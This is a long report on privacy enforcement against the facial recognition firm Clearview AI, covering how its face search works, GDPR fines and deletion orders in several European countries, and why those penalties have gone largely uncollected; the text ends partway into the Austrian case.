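# Enforcement against Clearview AI and what it teaches about controlling replicable AI

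## The company, its face search engine and the law it was judged under

Clearview AI is an American company that sells searches of a very large collection of face photographs, mainly to police forces and other government agencies. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded it in New York in 2017. Its programs copied the photographs from public websites without the consent of the people in them, and few outsiders knew of the business until *The New York Times* described it in January 2020. Data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, then opened investigations in Europe, Canada and Australia. They found that the company had broken the law, and most told it to erase data. The fines came to about €96 million in the European Union and £7.5 million in the United Kingdom. By published accounts, Clearview has paid none of the EU fines, and it still operates. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview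 AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the BIA, a US federal agency, was using Clearview and wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations.

*In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a US federal appeals court ruling, describes Clearview as a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in New York and calls it "an undercapitalized start-up". Its early customers included private firms that wanted to identify people in security camera footage. Since a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, it has sold only to government agencies and their contractors. It has no office in the EU. When the Dutch authority fined it in 2024, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that it had no customers there either and that EU privacy law therefore did not apply to it (CDO Magazine,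 2024).

### How the search works

Two documents describe the system in detail. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) reports an inquiry by four Canadian authorities. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British appeal ruling, reproduces the lower tribunal's findings of fact. Both accounts rely largely on information from Clearview, but they sometimes differ. Clearview told the Canadian authorities that its crawler obeyed robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that automated visitors should not access. The lower tribunal found that Clearview's own crawler obeyed these files, but that outside contractors who also supplied it with pictures used programs that ignored them.

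The process begins with scraping, in which a program goes from one web page to the next and copies each picture along with the page's address, any caption and, on social media, the profile's name and description. The program cannot reach pages that require a password. Another program, much like the one that finds faces in a phone's camera, checks each picture for a face. Since 2022 Clearview has discarded pictures without one.

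Next, Clearview uses a neural network (a model that has learned its task from examples) to turn each face into a list of 512 numbers, called a face vector. Training adjusts the network until two photographs of the same person give nearly the same list, whatever the lighting or haircut, and photographs of different people give less similar lists. Clearview keeps the vectors in one database, the page addresses and captions in another, and the pictures on an outside cloud company's servers. It stores similar vectors close together, which makes searches faster.

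To identify somebody, a customer uploads a photograph. The same network computes a vector for it, and the system compares that vector with the stored ones. The customer then sees up to 120 pictures in order of likeness, each with a link to its source and a green or amber circle showing how close the likeness is. The system gives no percentage and does not confirm that two pictures show the same person, so the customer has to judge. Clearview told the Canadian authorities that it held no information about names or addresses, although the British findings list profile names among the data it copies. Clearview has little need to store more, because the links lead to pages that may show a person's name, employer or friends.

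Three numbers per face are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the database holds photograph A, with the vector (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), and photograph B, of somebody else, with the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.3). A detective uploads a new photograph, N, and the model turns it into (0.3, 0.6, 0.4). To get the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors, subtract them number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

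- N to A: √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14
- N to B: √(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.1²) = √0.62 ≈ 0.79

If the operator has set the system to show only faces closer than 0.5, the detective sees photograph A and its link, but not B. If A is then erased, the same search returns nothing, because B, the nearest remaining face, is too far away. According to the British findings, Clearview's system also returns no result rather than a poor one. But if the crawler finds another copy of photograph A after the erasure, the model will compute the same vector again and the next search will succeed. This is why a deletion order, an authority's order to erase data already held, usually comes with a ban on collecting more.

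### The model, the database and the service

The name "Clearview" covers three things that are useful to distinguish, because a legal measure may act on any of them and leave the others unchanged. The model is the trained network that turns a face into a vector. The database holds the copied photographs, vectors and links. The service is the business around them: the accounts, website, contracts and payments.

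The Canadian authorities, for instance, addressed the service by recommending that Clearview stop offering its tool in Canada, and the database by recommending that it stop collecting images and vectors of people in Canada and erase those it held. They recommended nothing about the model. If a fine can be collected, it makes the service more expensive to run, but it doesn't act directly on the service, the database or the model.

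Of the three, the database looks the hardest to replace. A rival could not use Clearview's vectors, because they do not work in any other system, according to the Upper Tribunal's ruling, but it could compute new ones from the photographs with its own model. Clearview's lawyers also seem to place the company's value in the database. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argued in a London court that a deletion order could end its business. The claim is plausible even for an order that covers one country's residents, although Clearview had every reason to describe the order as ruinous because it wanted it struck down. Clearview does not record which country a picture comes from, and it estimated in January 2022 that only about 2% of its images carried data on where the camera had been. To erase the British faces, it would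 first have to find them among more than 20 billion images.

### The rules the cases turn on

Most of the European decisions apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018 in every EU member state. The United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Both laws cover personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and place most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), a guide first published in 2019, explains that using personal data is unlawful unless the controller can point to a sound legal basis, the feature that most surprises American lawyers. In the United States, most kinds of business may use personal data unless a law forbids it.

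The possible bases in Article 6 include consent, a contract with the person and a legal obligation, none of which fits a company that copies strangers' photographs. That leaves "legitimate interests", which a company may rely on only where the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. According to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the Dutch authority held that Clearview's business interests did not qualify as legitimate interests.

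Article 9 is stricter about special categories of data, such as health records, religious beliefs and biometric data used to identify a person, which nobody may process unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A photograph on a social media page is ordinary personal data, but the British tribunal recorded no dispute that the vector a model computes from it is biometric data. Clearview has long argued that its pictures were already public. The GDPR has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the complainants in Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* argued that it could not cover this use. They seem right, because many of the photographs are posted by other people, and even someone who posts their own picture has not published a measurement of their face.

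Those rules bind Clearview only if the GDPR reaches it at all. This is the question of territorial scope, whether a law applies to a company outside the territory. Under Article 3(2) a company with no establishment in the EU is covered in two situations: when it offers goods or services to people there, or when its processing relates to the monitoring of their behaviour there. Clearview's customers are police forces elsewhere, so the authorities have relied on the monitoring clause, Article 3(2)(b). The British tribunal broke it down into four elements:

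1. somebody processes personal data;
2. the data belong to people in the territory;
3. the controller or processor has no establishment there;
4. the processing relates to the monitoring of those people's behaviour, so far as the behaviour takes place there.

The first three raise little difficulty in Clearview's case. The dispute is over the fourth, particularly what counts as monitoring. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal in London heard arguments on that question in October 2026.

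A foreign company that the GDPR covers in this way must also appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27, so that authorities and individuals have someone to write to. Clearview appointed none. *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, published by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, lists this among the breaches. The breach looks minor, but it leaves an authority without an EU address for its letters and decisions.

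Under Article 58, an authority that has found a breach can issue a reprimand, order a company to change its practices, restrict or ban the processing, order erasure, and impose a fine. Some national laws add periodic penalties, which a company owes for each day or other period in which it disobeys an order. The Dutch authority attached such penalties to its orders against Clearview, up to a total of €5.1 million according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

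### Why a small firm can owe €20 million

Article 83 caps fines for serious breaches, including those of Articles 6 and 9, at €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For breaches of lesser duties, such as appointing a representative, both figures are halved. In either case, the percentage sets the cap only if turnover exceeds €500 million.

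| Yearly turnover | 4% of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.4 million | €20 million | 200% |
| €500 million | €20 million | €20 million | 4% |
| €50 billion | €2 billion | €2 billion | 4% |

These turnovers are invented, but the rule does allow a start-up to be fined twice its yearly turnover, while a giant can be fined at most 4% of its own. The rule was not aimed at start-ups. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe the GDPR as an attempt to stop executives from treating privacy violations like parking tickets, and recall that the French authority's maximum fine in 2017, which it imposed on Facebook, was €150,000. Authorities must still keep each fine proportionate, so they were not obliged to impose the maximum on a company of Clearview's size. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it the maximum of €20 million.

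The Dutch fine of €30.5 million is higher still. Turnover cannot be the reason, because 4% of Clearview's turnover would reach that figure only if the turnover were €762.5 million. But the ceiling applies to a single breach, or to several that arise from the same or linked processing, and the Dutch authority found several breaches. Clearview had collected the data unlawfully, failed to inform people properly and left two requests for access unanswered. Presumably the authority treated some of these as separate conduct and added the fines together.

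### Why several authorities could act at once

A company with an establishment in the EU, such as an office, normally deals with one main regulator under what lawyers call the one-stop shop. If its European headquarters are in Dublin, for example, the Irish authority leads any cross-border case and the other authorities work through it. Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so no authority had the lead, and each could act for the people on its own territory.

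On 27 May 2021 Privacy International, a London charity, filed complaints with the British and French authorities, and partner organisations filed similar ones in Italy, Greece and Austria the same day. Privacy International presented them as a bid for coordinated action, since individual complaints had produced only isolated results. The national authorities then issued separate decisions on much the same facts, and each could fine Clearview up to €20 million. France, Italy and Greece each imposed that maximum. A Dutch fine of €30.5 million and a French periodic penalty of €5.2 million bring the EU total to €95.7 million.

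A company with an office in Dublin would probably have faced one large fine and one order covering the whole Union. Clearview had no office in the Union, which exposed it to more fines, but each order protected only one country's residents, and no authority could reach any Clearview assets to enforce its order. The Dutch authority noted that the company had carried on despite the earlier sanctions and took this as a sign of intent.

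### Replicable AI

Even if Clearview fully obeyed an order, that would not eliminate face search, because it is an example of replicable AI, a capability that others can rebuild cheaply from public models and data. The photographs are on the open web, and the model can be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

Other operators of face search exist. The Library of Congress describes how journalists in Germany used a tool similar to Clearview's in a search that ended a decades-long hunt for a domestic terrorist. The governing parties then proposed a law to let the federal police use comparable databases. The episode shows that face search is available outside Clearview, but not what it costs to build. Copying a downloadable model costs next to nothing, whereas gathering and storing billions of pictures takes money and time. Face search is therefore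 replicable to a degree, and it is easier to replicate for one city or one social network than for the whole world.

The Clearview cases are therefore relevant to the wider question of which measures can restrain a small operator that misuses openly available models, when it may have few assets within the authorities' reach and others can copy what it does. A measure might fail because the company ignores it, or it might restrain the company but change little because customers find the same search elsewhere.

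### The actions so far

The table lists the main decisions and hearings up to early December 2026.

| Date | Place | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2021 | Canada | Four authorities find a breach and recommend that Clearview stop and erase data |
| By May 2021 | Hamburg | Action on an individual complaint |
| November 2021 | Australia | Order to stop collecting and to erase data |
| December 2021 | British Columbia, Alberta, Quebec | Binding orders to follow the Canadian recommendations |
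| 16 December 2021 | France | Order to stop and to erase data within two months |
| 10 February 2022 | Italy | Fine of €20 million |
| 11 May 2022 | Illinois | Court settlement limits sales to private customers |
| 18 May 2022 | United Kingdom | Fine of £7,552,800 and deletion order |
| 13 July 2022 | Greece | Fine of €20 million and deletion order |
| 20 October 2022 | France | Fine of €20 million |
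| 10 May 2023 | France | Periodic penalty of €5.2 million |
| 10 May 2023 | Austria | Finding of a breach, with no fine |
| 17 October 2023 | United Kingdom | First-tier Tribunal rules that the authority lacked jurisdiction |
| 16 May 2024 | Netherlands | Fine of €30.5 million and four orders (announced 3 September) |
| 6 October 2025 | United Kingdom | Upper Tribunal reverses the 2023 ruling |
| 13 July 2026 | United States | Appeals court sets aside approval of a class settlement |
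| 19–21 October 2026 | United Kingdom | Court of Appeal hearing; no judgment reported yet |

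## France, Italy and Greece: maximum fines left unpaid

In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million. All three had received complaints from people who had asked the company what data it held on them and were unhappy with the answer or got none. Clearview argued at length with the Italian authority, gave the French authority a partial reply and then stopped responding, and, according to the Greek authority, never answered it. Clearview had paid none of the fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia.

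### France

Between May and December 2020 several people complained to the CNIL, the French authority, that they could not get Clearview to show them their data or erase it. The resulting decision, CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), describes one woman's request for her data, made through an intermediary. Clearview answered after seven letters and more than four months, and it demanded an identity document although it already had her photograph. It then sent her only the pictures and links its search had found, without the explanations the GDPR requires, such as why it held them and for how long. Clearview did not reply to a request for erasure.

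The CNIL sent Clearview a questionnaire in October 2020. The company returned it a month later with many gaps and did not state its legal basis for using the data. The CNIL received Privacy International's complaint in May 2021. On 26 November 2021 the head of the CNIL ordered Clearview to comply with the GDPR within two months, and the authority published the order on 16 December. Clearview did not reply. The CNIL sent reminders on 3 March and 4 April 2022, then appointed one of its commissioners to prepare a case for its restricted committee, the panel that imposes sanctions. Clearview sent no comments on his report and no representative to the hearing on 13 October.

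Four days later the committee found that the company had no legal basis for its database. It accepted that people who put a picture online can expect strangers to look at it occasionally, but not that they can expect it to be used in facial recognition software that most of them have never heard of. On the disputed question of monitoring, it reasoned that a search result is a behavioural profile because the linked pages can reveal a person's habits and opinions. It also reasoned that a customer who repeats the search can see how the profile has changed.

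Clearview had not disclosed its turnover, so the committee had little more to base the fine on than a press report valuing the company at €130 million in early 2021. It fined Clearview €20 million, about 15% of that valuation. It also ordered the company to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis, to erase the data it already had, and to send proof within two months of being notified. After that, Clearview would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, the highest daily rate French law allows.

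No proof came. On 13 April 2023, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice of the French decision, the committee imposed a periodic penalty of €5.2 million. At the daily rate it had set, that is the price of 52 days:

€5,200,000 ÷ €100,000 per day = 52 days

The delay may have been longer than that. If Clearview was notified when the CNIL published the decision, on 20 October 2022, its two months ended on 20 December, 114 days before the committee met again. Charging for all of those days would have produced a penalty of €11.4 million. The committee may have charged for only part of the delay, or the notification may have reached New York after the publication date. A CNIL spokesperson confirmed in TechCrunch's *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again* (May 2023) that the company had paid neither the fine nor the penalty.

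### Italy

The Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), began its inquiry on its own initiative after press reports. In 2021 it also received four individual complaints and submissions from two organisations. Its decision, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022), sets out Clearview's defence in detail. The company offered no defence in the French and Greek cases.

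Clearview said that it had no Italian customers and blocked access from Italian internet addresses. It argued that "monitoring" means following a person over time, whereas its search shows what is online at that moment, much as Google's does. It also said that the police who run a search decide what to do with the results, so the legal responsibility was theirs. Finally, it warned that proceedings against a company with no business in Italy would violate the public policy of the United States. That argument would matter again if Italy asked an American court to enforce the fine.

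The Garante rejected the comparison with Google because an ordinary search engine does not turn faces into biometric data, and because Clearview keeps a picture even after the original page has disappeared. Clearview had sent three of the complainants search reports containing 3, 13 and 9 pictures, which proved that it held data on people in Italy. In some of the complaints, the stored pictures reflected physical changes in the same person, which the Garante took as a sign of tracking over time. It held Clearview responsible, whatever its customers did afterwards, because Clearview had chosen the sources, built the algorithm and run the database.

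The Garante went further than the French regulator and found that Clearview had also offered services in the EU. The company admitted giving trial accounts to European government agencies until March 2020. Its privacy policy had told European residents that they could complain to their national authority and promised safeguards consistent with the GDPR. Clearview removed those passages in March 2021, after the Garante's first letter and before replying to it. These facts are good evidence that the company once thought European law relevant to it. They are weaker support for the Garante's finding, because the GDPR test concerns services offered to the people whose data a company uses, and Clearview had offered its accounts to police.

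The Garante divided the €20 million among the breaches. It charged €3.8 million each for breaking the GDPR's basic principles, for having no legal basis and for processing biometric data. Four breaches of the duties to inform people and answer their requests cost €2 million each, and the failure to appoint an EU representative cost €600,000:

3 × €3.8 million + 4 × €2 million + €0.6 million = €20 million

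The Italian regulator dropped one charge, about automated decisions, because Clearview's customers would make any decisions about people. Besides the fine, it banned further collection and use of data on people in Italy, ordered erasure, and gave Clearview 30 days to appoint a representative. Under Italian law, Clearview could settle for a reduced €10 million if it obeyed the orders and paid within 60 days. Disobeying the ban is a crime punishable by three months to two years in prison.

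### Greece

The Greek case began in March 2021, when Marina Zacharopoulou asked Clearview for her data (Biometric Update, *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*). That May, Homo Digitalis, the Greek digital rights group to which she belongs, complained on her behalf to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority and asked it to examine the company's practices as a whole (Homo Digitalis, 2022). The authority ordered Clearview to answer her request, stop collecting and processing the data of people in Greece, and erase what it had (Hellenic Data Protection Authority, *Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc*, 2022). It also fined the company €20 million, more than twice its previous record of €9.25 million, which it had imposed on the country's largest telecommunications group (International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine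 on Clearview AI*).

The three authorities arrived at the same sum from different lists of breaches:

| Duty under the GDPR | France | Italy | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic principles, such as transparency (Article 5) | – | Breach | Breach |
| Legal basis (Article 6) | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Limits on biometric data (Article 9) | – | Breach | Breach |
| Clear and timely answers to individuals (Article 12) | Breach | Breach | Breach |
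| Information about the processing (Articles 13 and 14) | – | Breach | Breach of Article 14 |
| Access to one's own data (Article 15) | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Breach | – | – |
| EU representative (Article 27) | – | Breach | Breach |
| Cooperation with the authority (Article 31) | Breach | – | – |

Penalties in the EU total €95.7 million, which also includes the French periodic penalty and the later Dutch fine. This is nearly three quarters of the valuation the French committee cited, and a debt that large could put a company out of business if regulators could reach its assets.

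### Can Clearview tell which faces are French?

The orders to erase data applied whether or not Clearview paid the fines, but the company said it could not erase the data. Solomon quotes Hoan Ton-That, its co-founder and former chief executive: "There is no way to determine if a person has French citizenship" from a public photograph. He said this made it impossible to delete the data of French residents.

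The French order covers people on French territory, whatever their citizenship, and the Italian and Greek orders are worded the same way. A Brazilian student in Lyon is therefore covered, but a French engineer who has moved to Boston is not. Clearview keeps the web address of the page where it found each photo and any caption, which may indicate where the person is, although Ton-That is right that a face alone shows neither nationality nor address.

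Suppose Clearview's crawler copies a team photograph, with a French caption, from the website of an amateur football club in Lille. No single clue proves where the players live, but together the clues make France by far the most likely country. The Garante found that a picture in the database could also carry its location, or the nationality and language of the person in it. Clearview replied that "location" meant only the data a camera sometimes embeds in a file, and that it did not pass this on to customers. Even if customers never see this data, Clearview could still use it to find pictures it has to erase.

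Only about 2% of the 20 billion pictures carry such location data, but that is still 400 million pictures, which the company could sort by country with an ordinary database query. If one of them places a person in Marseille, running that face through Clearview's search engine should bring up other pictures of the same person, including those with no location data. This would be expensive and would produce errors. It would catch tourists and lookalikes, and miss residents who appear only on foreign websites. Catching the wrong people would do little harm, however, since nobody is entitled to be in Clearview's database.

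Clearview has also shown that it can remove people one at a time. It offered to delete the pictures and links of two Italian complainants, and later to stop two people from appearing in its search results. It told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted certain data, and it took steps to screen out residents of Illinois. Its claim that deletion is impossible is therefore false for an individual who asks and supplies a photograph. Clearview could not have deleted all the data on a whole country's residents, but it could have deleted much of it and reported what was left. The CNIL received no such report.

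A partial deletion would still have been hard to maintain, because the crawler would find the same faces again. The company would probably have to keep the vectors of deleted faces to recognise and exclude them, and those vectors are themselves biometric data. The surest way to comply would be to stop collecting faces from sources likely to include people in Europe. Clearview would then lose a good part of its product, which may explain its refusal better than any technical obstacle.

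### Delivering the decision

To collect a fine, an authority normally has to formally deliver its decision to the company (called service), wait until the decision is final, and then seize assets if the company does not pay. Greece and Italy got stuck at service.

Clearview had no EU representative, so the Greek authority sent the papers to the Greek foreign ministry, which passed them to the consulate in New York. Service failed because no company representative turned up to receive them, according to a consular document that Solomon obtained. The document is dated September 2024, more than two years after the fine. Italy also went through its New York consulate and heard nothing back. In 2024 the Garante consulted the state's lawyers, the Avvocatura dello Stato, who advised it to hire an American law firm.

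Clearview could still have known about both fines, since newspapers had reported them and it had corresponded with the Garante throughout 2021. But formal service has legal effects that knowledge alone may not have. The Italian decision, for example, gives Clearview 30 days to pay after notification and, because it is based abroad, 60 days to appeal after the decision is communicated. Until it is served, Clearview can argue that neither period has begun and that the decision is not final.

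In April 2025 the Garante was still trying to collect its fine. Guido Scorza, the commissioner who had prepared the 2022 decision, said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy regulator, to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that an American judge could then order the company to cooperate (Biometric Update, *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, 2025).

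Trouble serving documents on Clearview cannot fully explain the unpaid fines, though. The CNIL recorded that it had summoned Clearview to the 2022 hearing by a letter delivered against signature, and it then imposed a fine and a penalty with no apparent delay from delivery, but France was not paid either.

### Nothing to seize in Europe

If the Greek consulate had found someone to accept the papers, the next step would have been to pass the debt to the Independent Authority for Public Revenue, which collects taxes and unpaid fines in Greece. A spokesperson for the data protection authority told Solomon that it could not register the fine for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. The revenue authority gave much the same reason, and added that it had no bilateral agreement under which another country would collect for it.

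A Greek tax official has no powers in New York. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), a study commissioned by the EDPB, applies this rule to data protection authorities, which are public bodies and so act for their states. Without American consent, they cannot inspect a server or take money from a bank account in the United States. This also weakens the deletion orders, because the CNIL has no means of its own to check whether Clearview has erased French people's faces.

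Kastlová's main example is another company, Locatefamily.com, which the Dutch authority fined €525,000 for failing to appoint an EU representative. The difficulty of collecting fines is therefore not limited to Clearview. The GDPR lets authorities issue decisions against companies anywhere in the world but gives them no way to collect outside the EU.

### Why an American court would probably refuse

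That leaves the courts of the United States, where Clearview has its assets. American courts enforce some foreign judgments, under rules that vary by state. A German supplier who wins a contract case at home, for instance, can often collect from a customer in New York. But courts throughout the country generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments for taxes, fines or other penalties. A court may enforce a payment that compensates someone for a loss, but it will refuse to enforce one meant as punishment, whether the foreign law calls itself criminal, civil or administrative.

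A GDPR fine falls on the penalty side of that line, because it goes to the state rather than to the people in the photographs and the regulation requires it to be dissuasive. The French periodic penalty is meant to make the company obey, but it too is paid to the state for disobedience, and the CNIL scaled it to the gravity of the breaches. Kastlová concludes that the fines would "with very high probability" be unenforceable in the United States. A court could in theory make an exception out of comity, the respect that courts show to foreign legal systems, but she knows of no case in which one did so for a foreign penalty.

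She lists what a decision by a European authority would need to have any chance:

1. It is final and enforceable in its own country.
2. The authority had proper jurisdiction, notified the company and gave it a real opportunity to contest the decision in court.
3. It does not impose a penalty or any other punishment.
4. It does not conflict with American constitutional values such as freedom of expression.
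5. Preferably, a court at home has confirmed it.

The fines fail the third condition, and the Greek and Italian decisions may also fail the first two as long as nobody has served them. Jurisdiction is another weak point. International law generally accepts that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, but the GDPR clause that covers foreign companies does not require such an effect. Kastlová thinks this makes a refusal more likely. The missing requirement may matter less in Clearview's case, since the CNIL estimated that several million people in France were likely to be affected.

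Scorza's plan looks more promising for enforcing the deletion order than for collecting the €20 million fine, because erasing unlawfully held data can be presented as a remedy rather than a punishment. But a judge would still decide what remedy to grant, if any, and Clearview could object that an order to erase pictures collected from public websites restricts free expression.

An Arizona court once enforced a Canadian securities regulator's order for the costs of its investigation, which the court regarded as compensation. A European authority could try the same, but it would recover only its expenses. Kastlová also suggests that authorities refer complainants to the courts. Zacharopoulou, for example, could seek damages in a Greek court and take the judgment to New York, where the rule against penalties would not apply. She would still have to persuade the American court that the Greek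 court had jurisdiction over Clearview, and pay lawyers in two countries for what might be a modest award.

### Help from other governments

Authorities knew of these problems before they issued the 2022 fines. *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023), written for the EDPB in 2021, warned that other countries might not enforce GDPR fines because they class such fines as public law, which states do not normally enforce for one another without a treaty. According to Solomon's summary, the stopgaps it proposed included formal agreements between European and foreign regulators and treating serious violations like cross-border crimes. The EDPB published the study on 13 April 2023, the same day the French committee added €5.2 million to a fine it had been unable to collect.

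The criminal route has some attraction because the United States has binding treaties with EU countries on legal assistance in criminal matters. Data protection authorities could use these treaties only where a violation is a crime. Disobeying the Garante's ban is a crime in Italy, which gives Italy a possible route that an ordinary GDPR case does not offer. Prosecutors would still have to show that somebody at Clearview had committed the offence, and the failed service of documents could cause trouble again.

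Agreements between regulators are easier to reach but weaker. When Kastlová wrote in 2024, the FTC had voluntary memoranda with the Dutch and Irish authorities, which cover only conduct that is unlawful in both countries. It had also joined a wider, non-binding arrangement for cooperation among privacy regulators. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework lets the FTC act against American companies that break its privacy rules, but only if they have signed up, and it does not cover fines that a European authority has already imposed.

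The FTC could therefore help Scorza deliver his papers, but it could not collect his fine. It could also choose to investigate Clearview under American law. Solomon reports that the CNIL had also turned to the FTC, and that the current US administration presents foreign sanctions on American technology companies as unfair. This makes it a bad time for European authorities to ask the FTC for help.

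Scorza complained in 2025 that he had no international convention to rely on. An EDPB report of 2 February 2026 gives little reason to expect one soon. The report, based on answers from 18 authorities, covers cooperation with countries whose data protection the EU considers adequate, presumably the easiest partners to work with. Even with these countries, authorities depend mostly on informal contacts and have few binding instruments, according to *Unlocking Global Data Protection* (2026), a summary by the compliance firm Captain Compliance.

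### Why Greece imposed the fine anyway

Two sources told Solomon that the Greek authority had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine to show how seriously it took the violations. "It's the strategy of name and shame," said an official with direct knowledge of the case. "We don't expect to get the payment." The official added that Greece was in touch with other authorities and would like to hear from any that found a way to collect.

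Even unpaid, a fine has some value. A reprimand would have been just as easy to ignore and would have attracted less attention. The fine also puts a figure on the violation that other authorities and potential customers can see. Even scholars who doubt that the GDPR can be enforced abroad, such as Christopher Kuner and Dan Svantesson, accept that a rule without enforcement, which Svantesson calls "bark jurisdiction", may work through a company's reputation.

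Kastlová warns that unenforceable provisions may discredit the law, and a company that sees four authorities fail to collect their fines has little reason to fear a fifth. Bad publicity works best against a business that needs the goodwill of the people it has wronged. Clearview sells to American police forces and federal agencies, which may not care much what a Greek regulator thinks of it. The French committee also limited the publicity from its decision by ordering that the published version stop naming the company after two years.

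Clearview did give up its European users, but the timing suggests that the fines were not the reason. The company told the Garante that it closed the trial accounts of European agencies in March 2020, after complaints it received through data protection authorities. That was almost two years before Italy imposed the first of the €20 million fines. Complaints and inquiries may have been enough to make Clearview leave a market where it had only a few trial users. The fines were meant to make it give up the photographs as well, which are worth far more to it.

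## Hamburg, Austria and the Netherlands: single deletions, a larger fine and the directors

The Hamburg and Austrian authorities asked much less of Clearview than France, Italy and Greece did. Each dealt with one person's complaint, and neither fined the company for its database. In 2024 the Dutch authority imposed the largest fine so far and said it would look into fining the directors personally. A year later an Austrian campaign group asked prosecutors to treat the company's conduct as a crime.

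### Hamburg: one man's face vector

Matthias Marx, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, asked Clearview for his data in January 2020, two days after *The New York Times* wrote about the company. He sent a photograph of his face and ignored a request for an identity document. Clearview sent him two pictures of himself, and said in February that it had deleted the photograph he had supplied. In May it sent a second report, which he had not requested and which also contained eight pictures of other people. EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021), which the Club wrote with the Austrian privacy group noyb, concludes that Clearview had apparently kept the photograph. That is likely, although the company could instead have searched with one of the pictures it had scraped.

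Marx complained to the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), which at first replied that the GDPR did not apply. It changed its mind after further submissions and wrote to Clearview in March and May 2020. It asked, among other things, where the pictures came from and whether people who request their data learn who has searched for them. Clearview's answers were vague. On 14 August the authority ordered it to answer 17 sets of questions and, according to HmbBfDI's *Auskunftsheranziehungsbescheid gegen Clearview AI erlassen* (2020), threatened a penalty of €10,000 for each set left unanswered, or €170,000 in all.

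The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online list of penalties, records this as a €10,000 fine for withholding information. The authority's annual report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2020* (2021), instead describes a coercive payment, which a German authority threatens in order to make someone act. It adds that Clearview then answered the questions sufficiently, so it seems the company never owed the money. The threatened sum was less than 1% of the later French fine, but it was enough to get answers, probably because answering took Clearview little effort and did not affect its database.

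Clearview had argued, as it later did in Italy, that a search is only a snapshot and not monitoring. In January 2021 the authority replied in a letter to the company (HmbBfDI, 2021) that Marx's report included an "archive photo" of students dated 28 November 2012. The authority took the date as proof that Clearview collects information over time, and the word "students" as proof that it records behaviour. This evidence is weak. Clearview did not exist in 2012, so the caption probably came from the stock photo site it had copied. The letter's better argument is that Clearview gathers a person's scattered photographs and profiles to identify that person, which amounts to monitoring even if nobody watches them from day to day.

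The letter asked Clearview to delete Marx's face vector, but not the photographs of Marx, and to confirm the deletion by 12 February. noyb's *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021) explains that the letter was a consultation before an intended order, though some accounts call it an order. noyb had asked for a ban protecting everyone in the EU, which was ambitious given that other authorities limited their orders to people on their own territory. According to noyb's chronology, the authority said in November 2022 that it had closed Marx's case and would continue on its own initiative. On 20 December it decided to take no more supervisory measures.

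### What a single deletion leaves in place

Erasing Marx's vector would have removed him from the search results, but perhaps only temporarily. As long as Clearview kept his photographs, it could compute the vector again without scraping anything. It might even do so by accident. If it replaced its model, it would have to process all its stored pictures again, which would recreate Marx's vector unless someone had marked his photographs for exclusion.

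Erasing the photographs too would prevent this, but perhaps only until the crawler next visited the pages they came from.

Even a permanent deletion would have removed only two known pictures from a database that then held more than 3 billion. Everyone else in Hamburg would have needed to file their own complaint, and Marx's took 11 months to produce a letter. By October 2025, according to noyb, Clearview claimed to have more than 60 billion photographs. If both figures are right, it had added an average of about 33 million a day since the Hamburg letter.

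A single deletion can still matter a great deal to someone hiding from a violent former partner, for example. Clearview is also most likely to grant this kind of request, because it loses almost nothing by doing so.

### Austria: the same breach, a slightly wider order

The Austrian case began on 27 May 2021, when noyb complained on behalf of a person who had learned through an access request that Clearview held their pictures. Clearview responded this time, with submissions in December 2021 and April 2022. The Austrian authority ruled against the company on 10 May 2023.

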